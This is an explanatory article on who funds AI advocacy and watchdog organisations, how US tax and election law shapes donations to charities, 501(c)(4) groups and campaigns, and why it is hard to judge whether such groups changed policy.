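# Funding AI advocacy and watchdog organisations: judging impact, taking donor advice and handling conflicts of interest

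## Who pays for AI advocacy and watchdog organisations

AI advocacy organisations try to change law, policy or public opinion on artificial intelligence through lobbying, campaigning or public education. AI watchdogs monitor the companies that build AI and publish what they find; they include outside evaluators, who test AI models for dangerous abilities. Nearly all of these groups are non-profits that rely on donations. Deciding whether to support one is difficult because political successes are hard to trace to anyone's work, much of the advice on where to give is shared privately, and much of the money comes from people who own shares in AI companies.

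The advocacy groups have different goals. ControlAI campaigns on the danger that AI could cause human extinction, and by spring 2026 its staff had briefed more than 250 lawmakers in the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany. PauseAI US wants to halt development of the most powerful systems. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a bipartisan group in Washington, lobbies Congress for safeguards but does not ask for a halt.

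Among the watchdogs, METR measures the length and difficulty of tasks that AI models can finish on their own. Epoch AI tracks what AI systems can do. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) works on independent audits of AI companies. METR refuses gifts from AI companies and their executives, while Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies, according to a March 2026 article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* Transformer has its own stake in this subject because its main funder is Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field.

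### Legal forms and other terms

Much of the vocabulary comes from American law, because most of the documented money is American. A 501(c)(3) is a US charity whose donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income. It may lobby only within limits and may not campaign in elections. A 501(c)(4) is a social welfare organisation, which may lobby without limit and do some election work. Its donors get no deduction and usually aren't named publicly. Many groups run one of each. For example, the Center for AI Safety, a research charity, has a separate lobbying arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund.

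A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, provided it names its donors and does not coordinate with candidates. Hard money means gifts directly to a candidate's campaign, which the law caps and makes public. Dark money is election spending whose original donors the public cannot identify. It often passes through a 501(c)(4).

There may be several intermediaries between the donor and the group. A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity. Donors take the tax deduction when they pay money in and recommend grants later. A grantmaker is a person or organisation that investigates projects and decides or recommends which to fund. Informal donor advice means recommendations that people give privately or in personal posts, outside any fund or regulated advisory firm.

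Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the organisation or the gift. Funding displacement is the part of a gift that replaces money another donor would have given. If someone gives a group $100,000 and a foundation cuts its grant by $60,000 in response, the displacement is $60,000 and the group is $40,000 better off. A conflict of interest is a financial, personal or professional tie that could bias a judgement, whether or not it does.

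### The main funders

The largest source of philanthropic money for AI safety is the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, launched a foundation called Good Ventures in 2011 to give it away. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, advises Good Ventures on its grants. Coefficient has directed more than $8 billion since 2014, according to the Associated Press story *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). That sum covers AI, global health, animal welfare and support for effective altruism, a movement that looks for the causes where a given sum does the most good. Coefficient's grants for technical AI safety, meaning research on making AI systems safe, rose from about $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025.

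Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Pollard reports, citing a spokesperson's statement to the *New York Times*, that the couple moved that stake into an undisclosed non-profit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally.

The other funders are smaller or give less regularly. The Survival and Flourishing Fund mainly distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It planned to give between $5 million and $15 million in its 2024 round but allocated over $19 million. The Future of Life Institute both campaigns and makes grants. It owes its size to a single gift from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum network, of cryptocurrency worth about $665 million. Jed McCaleb endowed the Navigation Fund with about a billion dollars from his cryptocurrency fortune, and its grants grew from $4 million in its first year to more than $60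 million by 2025.

Longview Philanthropy works mostly with other people's money. It advises wealthy donors and runs funds that pool their gifts. Transformer names the Astralis Foundation and the Effective Institutions Project as providers of similar services. (Longview has also given money to Transformer's publisher.)

AI companies and their staff pay for some of this work too. In 2026, Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a bipartisan group that argues for AI safeguards. By March 2026, Anthropic employees had given $401,250 to the campaigns of four state and federal politicians, according to Transformer's count from federal records.

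People in the field usually describe how concentrated this funding is by citing estimates from Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours. In January 2025, Todd estimated that over half of philanthropic money for AI safety came from Good Ventures, and that an organisation eligible for its support often got about 80% of its budget from it. Both figures are rough. They exclude spending by governments and companies, and they cover AI safety as a whole, in which research gets far more money than advocacy. Todd had just served as a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so he had seen many applicants' finances, but he was also arguing for other donors to step in.

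No later estimate of the share has replaced Todd's. Coefficient acknowledged in an October 2025 appeal for more funders that it held "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding". Since then its AI grants have grown quickly, but so have some alternative funders, so its share could have risen or fallen. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in July 2026 that Coefficient might grow a lot but he did not expect it to be overwhelmingly dominant.

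Since its change of name, Coefficient has openly sought outside donors who want to give more than $250,000 a year. If new donors gave their money to Coefficient, the field would depend less on one fortune but just as much on one set of grantmakers. Dependence on those grantmakers is what hurts a group whose application Coefficient has turned down.

### The expected money from AI shares

All of these sums are small compared with the value of the shares that people at AI companies have promised to give away. Whether those promises turn into grants depends partly on whether the owners can sell their shares, and as of December 2026 this differs between the two leading companies.

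Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November and listed on the Nasdaq the next day, raising $81.3 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to the *Fortune* article *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). The shares reached $111.50 on the first morning and closed at $87.64 on 23 November.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is still private. It filed preliminary papers for a listing in June, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026), but in September its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out going public in 2026. He called it "an ill-advised moment to go public" given "everything happening with safety" (Ma, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, 2026).

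At Anthropic the founders, the employees and the company itself have all promised shares, on very different terms.

Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. At the offer price, the pledge is worth $112 billion. Transformer put it at $37.8 billion in March, when private investors valued the company at $380 billion, so its value has roughly tripled in eight months and could fall as fast. Canelakes found that Anthropic's filing calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders have not settled the timing, amounts or recipients. A lock-up will also bar them from selling shares for up to a year after the listing, though they may be able to sell some after about six months.

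The employees' giving has firmer terms. About half of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 staff take part in a company programme that matches the shares they pledge. The company adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each pledged by newer employees. *TechCrunch* estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion of stock, which would draw roughly $53 billion in matching shares at a price of $95. Anthropic has filed the plan's rules with the US markets regulator. Weinberg reported in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the figures the company showed to prospective investors already included a non-cash expense for this giving.

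Anthropic matches donations in what it calls Class N stock. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), that class has the same economic rights as ordinary shares but almost no votes, so a charity that receives it gains no real say over the company. Most employees cannot sell or give away the bulk of their holdings until spring 2027. Many will use donor-advised funds. Donors cannot take back what they put into such a fund, but the law sets no minimum yearly payout, so the money can sit there for years before it reaches a working charity.

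In October 2026, Anthropic itself committed 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholders' approval (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). Its board may add a further 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. The filing shows that the fund received 846.8 million shares, worth about $74 billion at the price of 23 November, so this transfer, unlike the founders' pledge, has happened. But the fund is a company wholly owned by Anthropic, with no published timetable for paying anything out. Anthropic also says none of the fund's Anthropic equity will go to lobbying or political giving in any country, which rules out funding much of what advocacy organisations do.

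*TechCrunch* calculated that the fund, the employees' pledges and the match were together worth about $156 billion at $95 a share. Canelakes recalculated the total at later prices as $144 billion at $87.64 a share and about $136 billion at the offer price of $83. The founders' $112 billion would be in addition to these totals.

OpenAI's equivalent is the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit side of the company. It holds about 25.8% of OpenAI, worth roughly $220 billion at the spring 2026 valuation of $850 billion. The foundation already owns this stake, so it doesn't depend on anyone honouring a pledge, but it does have to turn shares in an unlisted company into cash. One of its early senior hires, Jacob Trefethen, came from Coefficient to run its life sciences work, which suggests that medical research will get a good part of the early money.

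Advocates and watchdogs may receive very little of this money. Anthropic's other commitments in 2026 include $150 million for a fellowship that places early-career workers in non-profits, $200 million for work on AI and the labour market, and $50 million for charities around San Francisco. The non-profits that told Pollard they were preparing for the windfall are working on extreme poverty and wild animal welfare. Even so, one per cent of $136 billion is nearly ten times what Coefficient granted for technical AI safety in 2025.

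Past experience gives some reason for caution about when donations will arrive. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", although he expects people with AI money to feel more urgency than their predecessors did. Groups in this field also remember the Future Fund, a grantmaker funded by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. When FTX collapsed in 2022, amid fraud by its founder Sam Bankman-Fried, organisations that had counted on promised grants lost them, and some had to return money already paid. Jeff Kaufman, a charity director who has written about the coming Anthropic money, told Transformer that a repeat of those clawbacks is unlikely, because Anthropic's staff earned their shares legitimately. That seems right for gifts already made, but a group that hires staff in 2026 because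 it hopes for a gift in 2027 still risks not receiving it.

### What industry spends, and what safety groups spend

Advocates for AI safety often justify their appeals by pointing to the industry's political budget. The main figures for 2025 and 2026 are these.

| Spender | Purpose | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven large technology companies | Federal lobbying, all subjects | Over $105 million | 2025 |
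| Nvidia, the chipmaker | Federal lobbying | $4.95 million | 2025 |
| OpenAI | Federal lobbying | $2.99 million | 2025 |
| Leading the Future, an industry super PAC | Election fund | $125 million | Spring 2026 |
| Meta | Super PACs for state elections | $65 million | 2026 |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Federal lobbying | $310,000 | 2025 |
| Anthropic, to Public First Action | Policy advocacy | $40 million | 2026, to November |
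| Anthropic employees | Gifts to four candidates' campaigns | $401,250 | To March 2026 |

The most common comparison, between the first row and the Action Fund's $310,000, overstates industry's lead at more than 300 to one. The companies' total includes lobbying on tax, privacy, competition and other issues, while the $310,000 covers only one of several safety groups. A narrower measure is the income of outside lobbying firms from clients with an interest in AI, which was almost $92 million in the first three quarters of 2025. That figure is also too high, because US disclosure forms list the subjects of a contract without splitting the fee between them. The consumer group Public Citizen counted lobbyists instead and found that more than one in four federal lobbyists were working on AI, most of them for corporate clients. Industry is far ahead on all of these measures. OpenAI alone, which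 had spent only $260,000 on lobbying in 2023, outspent the Action Fund almost ten to one in 2025.

The gap is narrower in election funding, and the sides are harder to tell apart. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour AI safety rules. This was the safety side's largest political gift, and about a third of what Leading the Future had in hand. But Anthropic is one of the companies those rules would bind, so it has its own interest in how the law turns out. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, is a leading donor to Leading the Future. Much of the apparent contest between industry and its critics is therefore between two AI companies, or at least between the people who run them.

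Some safety organisations are well funded. Coefficient's grants in 2025 included nearly $40 million for MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, $36.6 million for the research group Redwood Research and $25.6 million for BlueDot Impact, which runs courses. Each grant was more than eighty times what the Action Fund spent on lobbying that year, though large grants often cover several years. Coefficient also funds policy work at charities such as the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, but its best-known grant to a lobbying organisation was $3 million for Americans for Responsible Innovation in August 2024. Safety money goes overwhelmingly to research and training, partly because of tax law and partly because large foundations are wary of politics. A donor with neither constraint can fund work that these foundations avoid.

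## Choosing between a charity, a lobbying group and a political campaign

American law allows different kinds of organisation to do different kinds of political work, so a donor who wants to influence AI policy has to choose a legal form as well as a group. The legal form determines what a gift may pay for and how much of it the donor gets back in tax.

### What each legal form permits

The table compares the four main forms under the federal rules for 2026. The tax entries follow a comparison chart from the IRS, the US tax agency. The gift caps follow *Contribution limits*, a guide from the Federal Election Commission (FEC).

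| | 501(c)(3) charity | 501(c)(4) group | Super PAC | Federal candidate's campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | Limited | Unlimited | Limited | Limited |
| Election work | None, except non-partisan voter education | Allowed if it is not the primary activity | Unlimited, but independent of candidates | Unlimited |
| Who may give | Anyone | Anyone, but foreign money may not pay for election work | Individuals, companies, unions and committees; no foreign nationals, federal contractors or national banks | Individuals and ordinary PACs; no companies, non-profits, unions, federal contractors or foreign nationals |
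| Cap on a person's gift | None | None | None | $3,500 per election |
| Donor's tax deduction | Yes, within limits | No | No | No |
| Tax on the group's investment income | None, except for private foundations | Usually none | Yes | Yes |
| Public record | Annual return, usually without donors' names | Annual return, usually without donors' names | Spending, and donors of more than $200 a year | Spending, and donors of more than $200 per election cycle |

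The ban on charities campaigning in elections is absolute. According to the IRS's *Restriction of political campaign intervention by Section 501(c)(3) tax-exempt organizations*, even a spoken endorsement on a charity's behalf breaks it, and the charity can lose its tax exemption. A charity may still hold a public forum on AI with the candidates or publish a voter guide, as long as neither favours any candidate.

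IRS guidance allows a 501(c)(4) to make lobbying its main activity, but not election work. The rule doesn't set a percentage limit on election work, and some groups interpret it aggressively and put up to 49% of their spending into campaigns, according to Nonprofit Law Blog's *501(c)(4) Social Welfare Organizations*. The IRS considered writing clearer rules, but in 2016 Congress barred it from spending any money on them, according to Alliance for Justice's *Primer on Social Welfare Organizations* (2018).

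Since the Supreme Court's 2010 *Citizens United* decision, a 501(c)(4) may also pay for advertisements that tell people how to vote, as long as it does not coordinate them with a candidate. Bolder Advocacy's *Election Year Activities for 501(c)(4) Social Welfare Organizations* (2018) explains the conditions. A 501(c)(4) may also give to a super PAC, which must name the 501(c)(4) as a donor but does not have to name the 501(c)(4)'s own donors.

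A donor's nationality can limit the choice, which matters because AI companies recruit from all over the world. Foreign nationals may not give to campaigns or super PACs in any federal, state or local election, according to the FEC's *Who can and can't contribute to a nonconnected PAC*. The ban does not cover green card holders, as the Washington Public Disclosure Commission's *From whom may I accept contributions?* confirms. So an engineer in San Francisco on a temporary visa can fund a charity's research or a 501(c)(4)'s lobbying, but not any election spending. The engineer can't pass the money through a colleague either. The FEC's *Who can and can't contribute* lists gifts in another person's name as prohibited, along with company bonuses that reimburse staff for their donations.

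The $3,500 cap applies separately to the primary and the general election, so one person can give a candidate $7,000 over a normal race. An ordinary PAC, which can pass money on to candidates, can accept up to $5,000 a year from each person. Anyone who wants to put $1 million into one race therefore has to use a super PAC or a similar independent group. These caps cover only federal races, and each state sets its own for governors and legislators.

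The 2025–26 caps on gifts to candidates applied until 3 November 2026. The commission had announced them in January 2025 and backdated them to 6 November 2024, according to the legal blog Political Law Briefing (2025). If it does the same again, a gift made in December 2026 to a candidate for 2028 will be subject to caps it has not yet announced, though they are unlikely to be lower than the previous ones.

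### How much a charity may lobby

Charities can do more lobbying than many donors assume. The default rule is that lobbying may not be a "substantial part" of a charity's work, and the law doesn't say how much is substantial. A charity can replace this rule with a fixed spending limit by filing a short form, Form 5768, under section 501(h) of the tax code. The IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* gives the scale, which depends on what the charity spends on its mission in a year. For a charity that spends $2 million, it works out as follows:

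- 20% of the first $500,000, which is $100,000
- 15% of the next $500,000, which is $75,000
- 10% of the next $500,000, which is $50,000
- 5% of the remaining $500,000, which is $25,000

The charity may therefore spend up to $250,000 on lobbying, an eighth of its budget. The spending used to calculate this limit excludes the costs of managing investments, running unrelated businesses and some fundraising, according to the Minnesota Council of Nonprofits' *Nonprofit Lobbying and the 501(h) Election*.

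No more than a quarter of the allowance, $62,500 in this case, may go to grassroots lobbying (Political Law Briefing, 2026). Direct lobbying means giving lawmakers or their staff a view on particular legislation. Grassroots lobbying means urging the public to do so, for example by asking readers to ring their senator about a bill.

The lobbying allowance is capped at $1 million, which a charity reaches when it spends $17 million a year. A charity with a budget of $50 million can therefore spend at most 2% of it on lobbying.

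A charity that goes over the limit pays a tax of 25% on the excess, so the $2 million charity would owe $25,000 if it spent $350,000 on lobbying. It risks losing its exemption only if it lobbies excessively over a four-year period. A charity that never filed the form is in a worse position. If it loses its exemption for lobbying too much, it can owe 5% of everything it spent on lobbying that year, and managers who knowingly approved the spending can owe another 5%, according to the IRS.

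Much of what AI advocacy organisations do is not lobbying in this legal sense. A charity can publish a report on the danger of human extinction or argue in the press that companies should stop building more powerful systems, and none of the cost counts as lobbying unless the message takes a side on specific legislation. Comments to a government agency on a proposed regulation don't count either. Nor does volunteers' time under the 501(h) test, which measures only spending.

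By this scale, a charity spending $3.2 million a year may lobby up to $310,000. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a 501(c)(4), spent the same amount on federal lobbying in 2025, so a mid-sized charity could lawfully have paid for all of it. The comparison is approximate, because the form on which lobbyists report to Congress defines lobbying a little differently from tax law. A group needs the 501(c)(4) form when it wants to lobby on a much larger scale, run large campaigns that ask the public to contact lawmakers, or take part in elections.

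### Why foundations and donor-advised funds rarely pay for lobbying

The rules are stricter for private foundations, the grantmaking charities that usually get their money from one person or family. According to the IRS, a foundation owes tax on what it spends on lobbying or election campaigns. It may still support a charity that lobbies, in two ways.

A foundation can give money for a charity's general work if it doesn't earmark the grant for lobbying, even if the charity later spends some of the money on lobbying, according to the IRS's *General support grants to public charities*. The IRS's *Specific project grants* explains that a foundation can also fund a particular project, up to the part of the budget that is not for lobbying. If a charity plans a $400,000 project on AI legislation that includes $100,000 of lobbying, a foundation may give up to $300,000, and another donor has to supply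 the rest.

A grant to a 501(c)(4) takes more work. The foundation owes tax on the grant unless it exercises what the tax code calls expenditure responsibility (IRS). It must first look into the group, and the IRS's *IRC Section 4945(h)* says this inquiry must be "complete enough to give a reasonable person assurance" that the money will serve its purpose. Both then sign an agreement that restricts how the group may use the grant. The group must account for the money every year and file a final report, according to the IRS.

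The foundation must report the grant to the IRS every year until the group has spent it all. Each report must state how much the group has spent and whether, to the foundation's knowledge, it has diverted any of the money, according to the IRS's *Reports to the Internal Revenue Service*. A foundation that skips these steps faces a tax of 20% of the grant and must correct the error, according to *Risks in Making Foundation Grants to Organizations Awaiting Their Tax Exemption*, a guide by the law firm Quarles.

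This paperwork allows the foundation to fund the 501(c)(4)'s charitable work, such as research or public education, but not its lobbying. If the group has other money, the grant can free that money for lobbying. The law firm Adler & Colvin's *Proactive Grantmaking Can Reach Beyond the Public Charity Grantee* (2017) says that many foundations, especially those without professional staff, hesitate to make such grants.

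The sponsor of a donor-advised fund is a public charity, so it may legally earmark grants for lobbying. But an earmarked grant counts against both the sponsor's lobbying limit and the recipient's, according to Bolder Advocacy's *Private and Public Foundations May Fund Charities that Lobby* (2018). A large sponsor's thousands of accounts share one limit of at most $1 million a year, so a handful of gifts could exhaust it. Sponsors that give to a 501(c)(4) have much the same monitoring duties as a foundation, and most prefer to fund only charities. Because sponsors are charities, they may not give to candidates or super PACs.

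A donor who pays into one of these funds has largely chosen the recipient's legal form, perhaps years before choosing the recipient. This will matter for the Anthropic shares, because employees are likely to put many of them in such accounts. That money can go to a charity that lobbies, as a grant for general support, but it cannot later be spent on elections.

### What the tax deduction is worth

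Individuals giving from a bank account face none of these restrictions, but they lose the tax deduction if they give to a political campaign or, generally, to a 501(c)(4) (IRS, *Donations to Section 501(c)(4) organizations*).

Two changes to the charitable deduction took effect in 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tax Issues Relating to Charitable Contributions and Organizations* (2026). Donors who itemise (list their deductions one by one) can now deduct only the part of their giving above 0.5% of their adjusted gross income, roughly their income before deductions. The deduction now saves them at most 35 cents per dollar deducted, even if they are in the top tax bracket of 37%.

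For a donor in that bracket with income *A* who gives *X* in cash to charity, and nothing else that year, the real cost is:

cost = *X* − 0.35 × (*X* − 0.005 × *A*)

A donor with an income of $5 million who gives $1 million to a charity gets no deduction for the first $25,000. Deducting the other $975,000 saves 35% of that amount, or $341,250, so the gift costs the donor $658,750. Giving $658,750 to a 501(c)(4) would cost the donor the same. A dollar therefore has to do about 1.5 times as much good at the 501(c)(4) as at the charity to justify giving there instead.

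The Tax Adviser's *Planning for new charitable contribution limits* explains that the 35% figure comes from reducing the deduction by two thirty-sevenths while the top rate stays at 37%. In the example, the $975,000 deduction falls to about $922,300, and 37% of that is $341,250. For 2026, the reduction affects single people with taxable income above $640,600 and married couples above $768,700.

The equal-cost figure is lower if a state also allows a deduction. It is also lower, at $650,000, for someone whose other donations have used up the 0.5% floor. Someone in the 24% bracket who is past the floor recovers only 24 cents per dollar given to charity, so a 501(c)(4) has to be about 1.3 times as effective per dollar as a charity to achieve as much for the same after-tax cost.

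Donors whose gifts for the year don't exceed the floor of 0.5% of income get no tax advantage from choosing a charity over a 501(c)(4). An engineer with an income of $3 million who gives $15,000, and nothing else that year, has given exactly 0.5% and deducts nothing, so the gift costs $15,000 either way. If the engineer saved up and gave $75,000 to a charity once every five years, $60,000 of it would be deductible, saving $21,000 in tax. The Tax Adviser recommends bunching gifts this way, since most donors can never recover what they lose to the floor.

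Most Americans don't itemise their deductions. In 2022 only 7.5% of people who filed returns claimed an itemised deduction for charity, according to the Congressional Research Service. People who don't itemise can now deduct up to $1,000 of cash gifts to charity, or $2,000 for a couple, so tax should hardly affect their choice for gifts above that amount.

The tax advantage of giving to a charity is larger for appreciated stock. Suppose the donor with a $5 million income has held $1 million of shares for more than a year, and they originally cost next to nothing. Selling them would normally incur 23.8% federal tax and leave $762,000. If the donor gives the shares to a charity instead, nobody pays that tax, and the donor still deducts their full market value, which saves $341,250. The gift therefore costs the donor $420,750. A cash gift to a 501(c)(4) at the same cost would have to achieve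 about 2.4 times as much per dollar to match it.

Giving the shares themselves to the 501(c)(4) narrows the gap. The donor gets no deduction but owes no tax on the gain, because a gift is not a sale, and the group can usually sell the shares tax-free. For the same personal cost of $420,750, the donor can give shares worth about $552,000, so the 501(c)(4) has to be about 1.8 times as effective as the charity to match it. In 2021 the businessman Barre Seid gave his electronics company this way to a conservative 501(c)(4), which sold it for about $1.65 billion. The advantage shrinks if the group does election work, because it then owes tax on its investment income, up to the amount it spends on that work. The advantage disappears for a super PAC or a campaign, because the law treats a gift of appreciated shares to a political organisation as a sale by the donor.

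The deduction matters much less for very large gifts. A donor can deduct gifts of appreciated stock to charities only up to 30% of income each year, and can carry the excess forward for five more years. Someone with a steady income of $5 million a year who gave $100 million of shares to a charity could deduct at most $9 million, saving about $3 million in tax. Giving the same shares to a 501(c)(4) would therefore cost that person only slightly more. Many of Anthropic's early employees could be in this position, with fortunes far larger than their salaries.

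An employer's match can matter more than any of these rules. If a three-for-one match, like the one for Anthropic's longer-serving staff, covers only charities, a gift of $1 million in stock becomes $4 million for a charity. At the same personal cost to the donor, a 501(c)(4) would receive $552,000.

The tax rules could also change. UCLA Law's *Anthropic, OpenAI Tax-Exempt IPO Move to Stoke Congress' Ire* summarises an article in which the tax scholar Ellen Aprill explains that donors can both deduct the shares' value and avoid tax on the gain. Several members of Congress have objected to the lost government revenue.

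### Whether individuals should favour 501(c)(4) groups

Some people who write about AI safety giving argue that individuals should move their money from charities to 501(c)(4)s. They say that research charities already receive grants of tens of millions of dollars, while foundations and donor-advised funds can't pay for lobbying and the big funders worry about their reputations. Individuals have neither problem, so these writers think a donor should work out what a planned charitable gift would cost after tax relief and give that smaller sum to a 501(c)(4), where they expect it to do more.

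The legal part of the argument is mostly correct, but the inference that these groups are short of money because foundations cannot easily fund them is weak. Public First Action, a 501(c)(4), has received far more from Anthropic alone than the Action Fund spends on lobbying in a year. Companies and rich individuals can make donations that foundations cannot, so a donor has to check the particular group's finances.

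Michael Dickens, who publishes long explanations of his donations, raises a different objection. He broadly agrees that advocacy deserves more money but thinks the division between research and advocacy matters more than the one between 501(c)(3) and 501(c)(4). Several advocacy organisations are charities, and he names PauseAI US; Palisade Research, which demonstrates dangerous behaviour by AI models; and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a former research group that now argues for an international halt. Lobbying is only one kind of advocacy, and Dickens is unsure whether it is worth more than the kinds that charities can do freely.

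Defenders of the original argument reply that a donor can still infer from an organisation's legal form who else could fund it. A foundation could fund PauseAI US, for example, but not the Action Fund's lobbying. Dickens answers that nearly all the advocacy charities he named are short of money anyway, with MIRI a possible exception. He thinks most large funders dislike advocacy about extinction risk whatever its legal form, and that the Survival and Flourishing Fund is one of the few that support it.

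Dickens has the stronger argument. If the law were the main obstacle, funders would have given to advocacy charities, which foundations can support with a simple grant for general work. Instead, they have given to charities that do research, training and policy analysis. In 2025, for instance, Coefficient made grants of more than $1 million to GovAI, a research centre on AI policy, and to the Oxford AI Governance Initiative. However, Dickens relies on his own knowledge of a handful of groups and acknowledges a bias towards advocacy. He also thinks the shortage may not last, which seems even more likely now that Anthropic has listed its shares.

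The tax figures support his case. If an advocacy charity and a 501(c)(4) are equally good and equally short of money, a top-bracket donor should choose the charity, because it receives 50% more for the same after-tax cost to the donor. The 501(c)(4) is the better choice when it does something the charity can't. If a group runs both, a donor can check this by comparing the charity's lobbying, reported in Schedule C of its public annual tax return (Form 990), with its 501(h) limit. If the charity has used only a third of its allowance, more money for the 501(c)(4) may pay for work the charity could have done with deductible gifts. If the charity is close to its limit, or the plan is a large campaign to get voters to ring Congress, the 501(c)(4) needs the money.

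Practical limits may decide the choice first. Dickens's favourite lobbying organisation is ControlAI, partly because it publishes so much about what it does, but in spring 2026 it was accepting only gifts of $100,000 or more. He also points out that outsiders find it hard to tell which lobbyists are any good. A donor who needs a 501(c)(4) to be 1.5 or 2.4 times as effective as a charity has to be able to estimate what each achieves.

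### British and European rules

British law has no close equivalent of the 501(c)(4). In England and Wales, a charity may campaign for a change in the law if this serves its charitable purpose, and there is no percentage limit like the one in section 501(h). But a charity may not exist for a political purpose or support a party or candidate. A group whose whole aim is to pass an AI law generally has to operate as an ordinary non-profit company.

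Such a company can't use Gift Aid, which lets a charity reclaim 25p from the government for every pound a UK taxpayer gives. Britain has traditionally put tighter limits on what parties and candidates spend in elections than on what donors give. Parties can accept sizeable gifts only from people on the UK electoral register and certain UK-based organisations, such as companies and trade unions, and they must report the larger gifts.

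The European Union leaves charitable status and tax relief to its member states, and some are stricter than Britain. In 2019 Germany's highest tax court ruled against the campaign group Attac, holding that influencing political opinion is not in itself a charitable purpose. However, under a 2009 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, a member state that gives tax relief for donations to its own charities can't refuse it for donations to an equivalent charity merely because that charity is based in another member state.

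Donors to groups that lobby in Brussels get less privacy than donors to a 501(c)(4). Non-profits on the EU's Transparency Register have to name anyone who gives them more than €10,000 and more than a tenth of their budget.

Americans usually get no tax deduction for a gift directly to a foreign organisation. Someone in California who wants to support a campaign in London or Brussels can often get one by giving to a US charity that makes grants abroad, but the charity must decide for itself how to use the money, and it is still subject to American limits on lobbying.

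## Judging whether an organisation changed policy

When an advocacy organisation asks for money, it usually claims to have helped pass a law or stop a bill. To check the claim, a donor has to work out what would have happened without the organisation. Evaluators of a charity that hands out mosquito nets can compare villages that received nets with similar villages that did not, but a donor cannot observe the same session of Congress without the organisation's work.

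### The attribution problem

It is hard to tell whether one organisation changed a policy, partly because many people try to influence the same policy at once. Evaluators call this the attribution problem. In *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) followed 98 issues in Washington and counted 2,221 major players, an average of 23 per issue. About 40% of them were government officials campaigning for one side.

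Even someone who knew every fact could not neatly divide the credit for a policy change. Suppose a bill passes by 51 votes to 50, and two groups each won over one of the 51. The bill would have failed if either group had not acted, so each can truthfully claim to have been decisive, and a donor who adds up their claims counts the law twice. If the bill had passed by 60 votes to 41, neither group would have been decisive, although both would have done the same work.

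Opponents also adapt, so a tactic's past success is weak evidence that it will work again. *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (2011), by the political scientist Steven Teles and the former foundation official Mark Schmitt, gives the example of mass phone calls to Congress. These once showed lawmakers that a cause had wide support, but they became nearly useless when every group organised them.

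Wins are rare and often come late. Teles and Schmitt compare two long, well-funded American campaigns that used similar methods. One ended in the 2010 health care law, while the other, for a cap-and-trade law to limit carbon emissions, never reached the Senate floor. They think the difference may have been mainly luck.

It is even harder to trace an organisation's role in stopping a bad law. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, and the Senate then struck out the ban by 99 votes to 1. PauseAI US had run a letter-writing campaign against the ban in May, according to Michael Dickens's *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025). Many state attorneys general, governors and child-safety groups also objected. With a margin of 98 votes, no group can show that its letters changed the result, though the pressure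 of the preceding weeks may have turned a close vote into a lopsided one. If a lawmaker drops a bill before introducing it, there isn't even a vote to examine.

All of these groups have a reason to claim credit, since their funding depends on it. Several can sincerely claim credit for the same policy change, because each knows about its own meetings but not everyone else's.

### What studies of lobbying find

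An evaluator can start with how often advocates get what they want. Baumgartner and colleagues drew organisations at random from lobbying disclosure reports, giving more weight to the busiest, and asked a lobbyist at each which issue they had dealt with most recently. The sample therefore included obscure disputes as well as famous ones. The researchers interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002 and followed each issue for about four years. By the end, policy had not changed on 58 of the 98 issues, while it had changed modestly on 13 and significantly on 27.

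Money was a weak predictor of which side won. The side with more of a given resource, such as lobbying budget or campaign contributions, won between 45% and 56% of the time, depending on the resource. This seems to be mainly because each side mobilises to match the other, so lopsided contests are uncommon. There were only 19 in the study. Defenders of existing policy were much richer in seven of these and won six. Challengers were much richer in the other 12 and got some change in five.

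In their statistical model, resources did have some effect. For a side seeking change, moving from the 20th to the 80th percentile in resources relative to its opponents raised its estimated chance of success within two years from 17% to 32%. After four years the effect had vanished. The administration's position mattered more. A side seeking change had a 24% chance of success within two years if the administration wasn't defending existing policy, and 6% if it was.

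These results are fairly encouraging for small public-interest groups. The average citizens' group in the study spent about $178,000 on lobbying, against more than $1 million for the average company, yet coalitions of citizens' groups with unions or professional associations won seven of the 16 issues on which they faced only business opponents. In one dispute, the AIDS campaigners ACT UP, who said they had no paid staff, were among the groups that opposed the drug industry's trade association over cheap generic medicines for Africa. Congress dropped the proposal, but President Clinton then put it into effect by executive order. A donor to ACT UP could have counted that as a win, but it is much less clear that Clinton would have acted differently without the group.

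AI safety groups mostly want new rules, so they are on the harder side of these contests. Their corporate opponents may also have more at stake. Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy* describes an analysis of the 2009 US climate bill, which found that lobbying by firms that expected to lose money was significantly more effective than lobbying by firms that expected to gain.

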